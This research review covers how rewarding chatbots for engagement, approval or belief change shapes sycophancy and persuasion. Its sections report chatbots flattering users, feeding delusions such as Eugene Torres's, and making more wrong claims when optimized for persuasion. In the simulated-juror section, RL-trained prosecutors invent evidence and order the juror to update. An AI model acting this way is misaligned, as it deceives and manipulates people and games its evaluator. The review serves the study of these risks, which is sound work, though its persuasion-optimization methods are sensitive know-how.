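Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, using a second step to remove any validating language from its replies. In 12 sessions over three weeks, participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group used none. The full sample was 1,364 people. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. Certainty also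 didn't build up over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot.

Yet people grew more attached to the sycophantic chatbot. Its users came closer than the neutral group to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

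If people take neutral replies as approval, the neutral chatbot may also have made them more certain. If they don't, the results mean that agreement attracts users without making them more certain than a balanced conversation would. Either way, training on return visits would favor the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one for reasons largely unrelated to how much it changes beliefs.

### The part people enjoy and the part that changes their views

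Political conversations give a similar result. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that participants rated their agreement with a position on an issue such as gun control before and after talking with a chatbot. Some talked with a chatbot that affirmed their view, others with one that questioned it, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

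The third experiment tested an agreeable chatbot's facts and validation separately. Some versions gave people facts about the topic, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. One-sided facts drove the change in people's attitudes, and validation drove how much they enjoyed the conversation. Akpinar and Berger found a similar split with emotional ads, which people shared equally often whether or not the entertaining part had anything to do with the product. Training a chatbot on approval would strongly reward validating people, but would give less reward for supplying the facts that change their minds.

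In the newest of these experiments, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) looked at whether users reward accuracy. They gave one model four sets of instructions, from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost anything. They tested how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions.

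| Chatbot's instructions | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions in which people's opinion changed | Discussions in which their confidence fell | Average number of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 3.57 |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 3.38 |
| Agree gently | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 3.41 |
| Agree strongly | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 3.28 |

People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It scored an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the version that agreed strongly. They didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one without instructions, which was already quite agreeable. Training on ratings would therefore push a model away from the accurate version, but these results don't suggest that the model would keep becoming more flattering.

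The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or how long they talked. A developer relying on ratings would have learned to avoid the accurate chatbot, while one relying on conversation length would have learned almost nothing. The study was small, though, and capped each discussion at seven exchanges. Accuracy and ratings also came from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people would knowingly choose a wrong answer. Participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone.

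### Influence that follows the user

An agreeable chatbot doesn't promote a position of its own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether movies are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. Either question is likely to get an affirming answer. If such answers make people more certain, the same chatbot moves users who ask opposite questions toward opposite beliefs.

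This is undirected influence, and it could be large even if average opinion stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues' one-point change in conviction came from a single conversation, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

To raise support for a policy such as a congestion charge, a chatbot has to challenge the people who oppose it, which users tend to dislike. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. But people preferred sycophantic chatbots, which they considered unbiased, and saw the challenging ones as highly biased. Rewarding approval would therefore train a chatbot to stop arguing with the people a persuader most needs to win over. The exception is a persuader who wants to harden existing supporters, since agreeing with them could both earn approval and strengthen their views.

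Training chatbots for approval may influence people partly by removing a correction that would otherwise have shifted their views. Estimates in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggest that conversations with an ordinary chatbot moved people somewhat away from their initial leaning, while conversations with a more sycophantic one had no clear effect.

### When users adopt new false beliefs

Some users' beliefs have changed drastically as they talked with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) recounts his case and reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 like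 it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

Repeated agreement can turn a faint suspicion into a firm belief, so even these beliefs, which seem new, may be existing opinions that were strengthened. In an invented example, someone gives a 5% chance to the idea that they have made a great mathematical discovery. They assume that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is right as if it is wrong, so each agreeing reply doubles the odds. After five such replies they are 63% sure, and after ten they are 98% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies were no evidence that the idea was right. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* simulates this kind of feedback loop and reports that even a user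 who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes can spiral into delusion.

Training a chatbot on approval can create new beliefs as well as amplify existing ones. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot gave users a false belief because they were happier to hear that a booking had gone through. Telling someone they have discovered an important formula can work in the same way. Approval rewards telling people what they would like to be true, which is usually close to what they already believe. The influence is still undirected, since nobody at OpenAI wanted users to believe in spirits or a false universe.

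The cases don't show how often engagement training causes such beliefs. They have no comparison group, and someone who is becoming delusional may seek out long conversations with a chatbot. Most people in the three-week trial showed nothing similar, but its chatbots kept no memory between sessions, and OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Ordinary product tests are unlikely to settle the question. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to affect the average rating, and some might rate the chatbot highly. A survey of beliefs could also miss them unless it asked about beliefs as specific as spirits, false universes and formulas that break the internet.

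## What does training on measured belief change teach that engagement does not?

Chatbots rewarded for measured belief change get better at arguing for an assigned position, partly by making more factual claims, and slightly more of those claims are wrong. The gains were a few percentage points at most when belief change was measured in real people, but both the gains and the amount of invented evidence were much larger when a language model played the listener.

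### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method as Chai's engagement filter, but its reward model predicted changes in opinion instead of whether users would keep talking.

The participants were British adults. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The project covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. The reward therefore favored persuasiveness in general, and the chatbot's instructions supplied the position. The filter worked in three steps:

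1. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
2. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.
3. The researchers randomly assigned new participants to chatbots with or without the filter and compared their opinions afterward.

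They also tried imitation, training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Chatbots | Method | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models (two sizes of Llama) | Reward model picks the reply | +2.32 |
| Open models | Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant |
| Frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and others) | Reward model picks the reply | +0.63 |

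With the filter, the smaller Llama moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation may have failed because the model was trained only on successful conversations. Some of those probably succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and copying the chatbot's side of them would teach a model little about what works.

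The gain in frontier models is less certain. One experiment found no effect and another found a gain of 0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies are more alike, which gives the filter less variation to select from (a smaller σ in the selection formula). They also think a less restricted filter could do better, because this one chose only among replies that used the same persuasion strategy.

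OpenAI's ordinary training changed GPT-4o's persuasiveness more than the filter did. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI uses user approval as one of its training signals, which may have contributed to these differences, but nobody outside the company can separate its effect from the other changes between the two versions.

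### More claims, and more wrong ones

The filter led the open models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate may be higher for the filtered models, but the reward model probably also selected for something else, such as claims that responded better to what the person had just said.

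A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of claims much more. It compared chatbots with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The chatbots were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. The researchers then coached the debaters using the chatbot that had beaten them, and also tested a chatbot that had to write as slowly and briefly as a person.

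| | Full-speed chatbot | Slowed chatbot | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 5 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Persuasion compared with the full-speed chatbot | – | −4.2 points | −4.1 points |

People talked with the two chatbots for almost the same number of exchanges, although one was much more persuasive. They had longer conversations with the slowed chatbot than with the debaters, who were just as persuasive. A developer who rewarded conversation length would have missed the difference in persuasiveness between the two chatbots and scored the slowed chatbot above the equally persuasive debaters.

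User ratings would have been a better guide. On 100-point scales, people rated the slowed chatbot 6.4 points lower for enjoyment and 11.8 points lower for how much they felt they had learned. Approval and persuasion can therefore go together when people like being informed. They did not go together in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, because validation made conversations enjoyable but facts changed attitudes.

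The debaters were as persuasive as the slowed chatbot with fewer than half as many claims, so the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Still, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

A reward for belief change can penalize a false claim only if the listener doubts it, and participants rarely did. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

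The 2025 study found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the rest of their data, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. Most likely, the reward favors making many claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

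### What remains weeks and months later

The reward model was trained on opinions that people gave right after talking, so the reward did not measure whether changes in belief lasted. The researchers measured this separately for two sets of conversations with GPT-4o. After one month, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set and 42% in the other.

Those conversations came from the first experiment, before the filter existed, so they can't show whether the filter's extra 2.32 points would last. If those points faded at the same rate as the rest, about 0.9 would remain after a month. The extra points could also fade faster if the filter favored arguments that impress people for only a few minutes.

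Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported a more lasting effect in an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it, while a comparison group talked with the chatbot about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues report that the conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories the chatbot hadn't discussed also fell.

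*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening criteria in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the authors told the journal a reanalysis supports their findings. In September 2026 they released corrected data on 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and their summary still gives a reduction of about 20%.

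Other experiments make it unlikely that the screening errors created the immediate effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attack by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with an unrelated conversation or a fact sheet. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar result for another kind of conspiracy theory in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people and found that most of the changes made little difference.

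The experiments with debaters had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Most of the effect had faded, as the table shows. The table also includes *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which used a chatbot to help people reflect and found no fading after two weeks.

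| What the conversation changed | Effect right afterward | Effect at the follow-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.41 standard deviations | Undiminished | 14 days |
| Opinions on British policy (GPT-4o) | Set to 100% | 36–42% remained | 1 month |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | About 20% lower | Still present | 2 months |
| Opinions on British policy (several chatbots) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
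| Opinions on British policy (human persuaders) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5–10 months |
| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |

The studies used different topics, models and delays, so the table doesn't give a single rate of fading. Changes in policy opinions may fade faster because people keep hearing arguments about taxes or immigration from others. The conspiracy conversations were also tailored to each person's theory. Tailoring added less than half a point to immediate persuasion in the 2025 experiments, but nobody there tested whether it made the effect last longer.

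Training on durable belief change would take far more data. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a 1.9-point effect takes about 46 times as many people as detecting a 12.9-point effect equally reliably. The developer would also have to wait months for each label, and some participants would drop out before then.

Immediate belief change might still be a reasonable substitute for lasting change if the chatbots that are most persuasive at first stay the most persuasive. One comparison supports this. The chatbots were ahead of the human persuaders right after the conversations, and 5 to 10 months later they were still ahead, by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). But a reward model has to rank two replies from the same chatbot, and this result only compares chatbots with people.

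### Training against a simulated juror

A developer can avoid the cost of surveys by asking a language model to play the listener and report its belief after each message. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) did this with cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model played a juror who couldn't see the list. After each of three rounds of argument, the juror gave the probability that it would convict.

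The prosecutor's reward was essentially the juror's final probability minus the initial one, regardless of what the evidence supported. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which, unlike a filter, can change what the model writes.

In the harder version of the task, the juror began with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt and had instructions to be skeptical. These are the results on 100 cases that the researchers had kept out of training:

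| Prosecutor | Average rise in the juror's belief, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |

The highest possible rise was 0.90, so the trained prosecutors left the juror about 96% convinced on average. They also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per case before training to more than six afterward. Both models also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

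Telling the juror what to believe also became more common, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief." This tactic may exploit a weakness of the simulated juror, because language models learn to follow instructions. A human juror might find the same sentence odd or pushy.

Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes, because the models got worse at recognizing their own false claims as training went on. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to spot fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. Penalizing those tactics directly cut their number by more than half. With the penalty, the juror's belief shift improved by only about 27% over training, much less than without it.

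### A simulated belief is another proxy

The simulated juror was told that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that any evidence it presented was true. The juror had no way to check, so an invented witness was as convincing as a real one. This setup explains part of the rise in fabrication. A real listener could doubt a claim, look it up or hear from the other side.

The experiments with debaters showed that people don't reliably detect lies either, so a model trained on human belief might also learn to fabricate. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 points with human listeners, while fabrications rose sixfold in the other study. This difference could come from who was listening or from how hard each study optimized. Separating these causes would require using the same training method with both kinds of listener.

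Simulated listeners can also update their beliefs in the wrong way. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built the set of Old Bailey cases that Wei and colleagues used. They found that large language models by default come fairly close to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, while people often depart from it in systematic ways. One model of those departures, due to Grether, can be written in terms of odds:

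odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is its probability if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if they are innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the juror follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror starts at a 10% probability of guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the juror ends at 50%. A juror who gives the evidence too little weight (β = 0.5) ends at 25%, and one who gives the presumption of innocence too little weight (α = 0.5) ends at 75%.

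A persuader trained against only one type of listener may learn to persuade that type and do worse with others. Cheng, Shen and colleagues found that small models trained against several types of simulated listener changed beliefs by 2.5–12% more than models trained only against Bayesian listeners. The result held even when the listener was a different model, GPT-5-mini.

The choice of simulator can also change which persuader looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message from a chatbot. About half of the people barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. Ordinary language models playing the listener didn't reproduce these patterns well. They moved toward the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while a simulator with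 an explicit network of related beliefs moved slightly away from it. In their evaluation, a language model rated this second simulator about as humanlike as real participants, so that score is itself a proxy.

People and language models also respond to different features of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared them using online discussions in which people had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The strongest signs of a persuasive reply were the same for both. But new content and assertive language swayed people more, while formatting and signs of credibility had more influence on the models and emotion had less. Training a system on a simulated listener would therefore reward better formatting, whether or not it persuades people.

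In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained small models against simulated listeners and asked 45 people to review the listeners' decisions in 149 conversations. The reviewers generally found the listeners' changes of opinion reasonable. This shows that the simulated listeners were plausible, but the arguments might still have failed to persuade the reviewers. The most useful check, which researchers have not done, would show real people a model's arguments from before and after training and compare how far each set changed their minds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated jurors may not respond as people would.

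### Changing opinions and getting signatures

Even a real person's stated opinion may be a poor guide to what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), using real petitions on topics such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. After talking with a chatbot, participants could open a separate page and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only participants who finished signing.

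In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, a conversation about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 people and other persuasion strategies, it raised the rate by 19.7 points. Support for the petitions also rose, so the conversations changed both opinions and behavior, at least for an action that takes a minute and costs nothing.

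The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

With so few conditions, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Random error in each condition's measured effect would also push the correlations toward zero. These correlations alone can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

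In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that let the chatbot combine all the others increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. A developer who chose the strategy that most changed opinions would have gained fewer signatures than one who picked at random, who would have added 19.7 points on average.

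How much people felt they had learned followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, it correlated at 0.87 with the effect on opinions and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. Facts seem to help persuade people but do little more to get them to act.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as the difference between persuading people and mobilizing them. A system rewarded for belief change would gain little from talking to someone who already agrees, although that person may be the easiest to get to sign.

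### What each reward favors

| Reward | What it favored | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | Replies that prolong the conversation | Belief, and much of what brings users back |
| User approval | Agreement and flattery | Accuracy, and any chosen position |
| Real people's belief right afterward | Arguments with more factual claims | Accuracy, durability and action |
| Simulated juror's belief | Invented evidence and orders to believe | Whether a person would be convinced |
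| Signing a petition (measured but not used for training) | A mix of strategies, including concrete plans and commitments | Whether anyone changed their mind |

A reward for belief change, unlike one for approval, gives a chatbot a reason to argue with people who disagree, because their views have the most room to change. In the 2025 experiments, the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive shifted views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

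A reward for belief change also depends on people engaging with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to talk with a chatbot, and they doubt that people would otherwise have such long political conversations. Because the strategies for getting signatures differed so little in effectiveness, they suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to see and engage with the chatbot at all. Switching from an average strategy to the best one would raise extra signatures per conversation by about 20%. A campaign could get the same increase in total extra signatures by persuading 20% more people to start a conversation, provided that the newcomers respond as the paid participants did.
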